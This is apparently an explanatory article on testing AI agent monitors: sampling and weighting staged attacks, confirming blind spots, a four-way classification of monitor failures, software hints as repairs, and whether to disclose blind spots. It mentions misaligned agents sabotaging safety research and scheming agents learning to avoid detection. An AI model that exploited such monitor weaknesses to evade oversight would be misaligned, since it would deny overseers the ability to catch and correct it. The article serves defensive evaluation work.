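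| Rule | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random draws, weighted towards high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing about 10% of the tests at random removed most of the bias with little downside. The weighted random draws nearly eliminated the bias, but their estimates varied so much that any single estimate would typically be further from the truth. Henderson and colleagues still favour weighted draws for public agencies that need a guarantee of no bias. A developer with one round of tests might reasonably prefer the 10% random share, if they report the possible bias.

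Weighting works only if every attack had some chance of selection and the developer recorded that chance. Suppose a developer tests 400 attacks drawn at random from the 1,000 with the highest predictions, and 100 drawn from the whole pool of 10,000. An attack in the top group has about a 41% chance of selection, so its result gets a weight of about 2.5. Any other attack has a 1% chance, so its result gets a weight of 100. If the developer had tested only the top 500, the other attacks would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could recover their miss rate. The developer should also record which version of the model it used for each selection, because refitting the model changes the probabilities.

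Choosing attacks by their recorded features needn't bias the slopes of a correctly specified regression, though some other ways of choosing them can. The weights matter mainly for estimating the average. They also describe only the pool of staged attacks, so they don't replace random audits of real runs.

### Confirming a suspected blind spot

A monitor can appear to have a blind spot by chance, especially when a developer compares many kinds of attack. If a monitor misses 10% of every kind of attack and the developer tests 20 kinds with 20 attacks each, there is about a 59% probability that at least one kind will show a miss rate of 25% or more.

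The developer should write down the suspected combination of features, then test it on tasks that weren't used to find it. Rerunning the old side tasks could just confirm that those tasks are hard. The attacks being compared should differ only in the suspected features. If the true miss rates are 30% and 10%, about 62 independent attacks of each type give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The results that first raised the suspicion shouldn't count towards the 62.

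### From a blind spot to a repair

Knowing which attacks a monitor misses doesn't tell the developer what to fix, but the monitor's written assessments can help. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, sorted failures into four kinds:

- The monitor didn't notice the harm.
- It noticed only part of it.
- It described the harm fully but accepted an innocent explanation.
- It described the harm and didn't excuse it, but gave a score below the threshold.

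The monitor in the invented payroll example noticed the harm and excused it, so giving it a shorter transcript probably wouldn't have helped.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether hints from conventional software analysis could fix such failures. Their software adds notes to a transcript that link related steps, mark security-sensitive actions and point out effects that the user's task didn't permit. They used six inexpensive monitors that, like Aether's, first select evidence and then score it. They took 200 failures from each monitor and counted how many of those attacks it caught when given the hints.

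| Kind of failure without hints | Failures | Rescued by hints |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not noticed | 621 | 149 (24.0%) |
| Harm partly noticed | 34 | 7 (20.6%) |
| Harm noticed and excused | 273 | 63 (23.1%) |
| Harm noticed but scored too low | 272 | 86 (31.6%) |

The hints corrected 305 of the 1,200 failures, about a quarter. The figure for partly noticed harm, 7 out of 34, is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 9% to 38%. A language model assigned the categories from each monitor's reasoning and a description of the attack, but that reasoning may not be what caused the monitor's score.

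The hints improved noticing by much more than is apparent from the table. With them, the weaker monitors selected the harmful step in about 91% of attacks, up from about 65%, and failures to notice almost disappeared in the more capable monitors. But in many of these cases the monitor still missed the attack, because it noticed the harm and then excused it or scored it too low. A developer who tracked only the miss rate would overlook this progress and might keep improving the search for evidence when the remaining problem was the monitor's judgement.

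In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Ben-Levi and colleagues kept the hints in place and replaced the weak model with a stronger one in one stage at a time. Using the stronger model just for scoring closed 84% of the AUROC gap between using the weak model for both stages and using the stronger one for both, while using it just for selecting evidence closed only 21%.

The rescue counts overstate the net benefit of hints because they omit attacks that a monitor caught without hints and missed with them. Suppose a monitor misses 600 of 1,000 attacks. If hints rescue a quarter of those misses but lose a tenth of the 400 catches, the miss rate falls by 11 percentage points, not 15. Ben-Levi and colleagues also note that the scoring model can give the same evidence a wide range of scores on different runs, so the monitor would catch some of the missed attacks on a second reading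 even without hints.

The overall catch rates avoid both problems. At a 5% false alarm rate, hints raised the catch rates of five of the six monitors, with the largest gain, 19 percentage points, for the weakest. The hints added only 16% to 19% to the text that the monitors read. Averaging several scores for the same evidence helped further. For one monitor, averaging five scores raised the catch rate from 51% to 60%.

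### Testing the repaired monitor

After a developer repairs a monitor, the old regression no longer describes it. A repair aimed at long transcripts might remove the effect of length and leave subtlety as the main cause of misses. The repair can also change the scores of harmless runs, so the developer has to reset the threshold before comparing miss rates.

The tests have to be new because the developer used the old ones to design the repair. Ben-Levi and colleagues revised their monitors' instructions repeatedly and kept a change only if it raised the catch rate on a development set of 200 attacks and 200 harmless runs. Some changes will have passed by luck, so results on that set would look too good. They kept all 400 runs out of the final evaluation, but the development attacks came from the same benchmark as the final ones, so the final result doesn't show how well the hints would work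 on attacks of a different type.

In *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, the best monitor's AUROC fell from 99.3% on the data used to tune it to 93.9% on a different test set. Tuning can't explain the whole drop, because the type of misbehavior also changed, from sabotage in the training data to reward hacking in the test set.

The new tests should include kinds of attack that the old monitor handled well, since a repair can create a new blind spot. If a developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one that does best on a held-out set, that set has become development data, and the chosen repair needs to be tested on a new held-out set.

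### Whether to publish blind spots

Developers who find a blind spot have to decide whom to tell. One reason to publish it is that other companies that build monitors on the same language models may share the weakness without knowing it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that measurements of monitors could inform how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. GovAI points out that developers use agents for safety research, where a misaligned agent could sabotage efforts to understand the risks it poses. The public can't judge whether monitoring would catch this sabotage if it sees only an average miss rate.

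The argument against publishing a precise account of what a monitor misses is that it also helps anyone who wants to avoid detection. That could include AI agents, since language models learn from public text. Repairs take time, and the hints study suggests that they may fix only a fraction of the misses. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help bad actors or future scheming agents. They published because their tools are preliminary and they judged that the work would help other researchers much more. Their reasoning is weaker for a blind spot in a monitor that already protects a deployed system.

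Much of the conflict between disclosure and security depends on how much detail is released. Regulators and other developers can learn a good deal from a statement that a monitor misses 30% of subtle attacks, given with the number of tests and the false alarm rate, while an attacker can learn little from it. The transcripts of those misses are far more dangerous, and few people need them. A reasonable policy is to publish how the tests were chosen and the miss rates for broad kinds of attack, and to share the exact combinations and transcripts privately with affected developers and an independent evaluator. Without the evaluator, a company could cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Setting a fixed date for publishing the miss rate, whether or not the repair has worked, would make that harder still.
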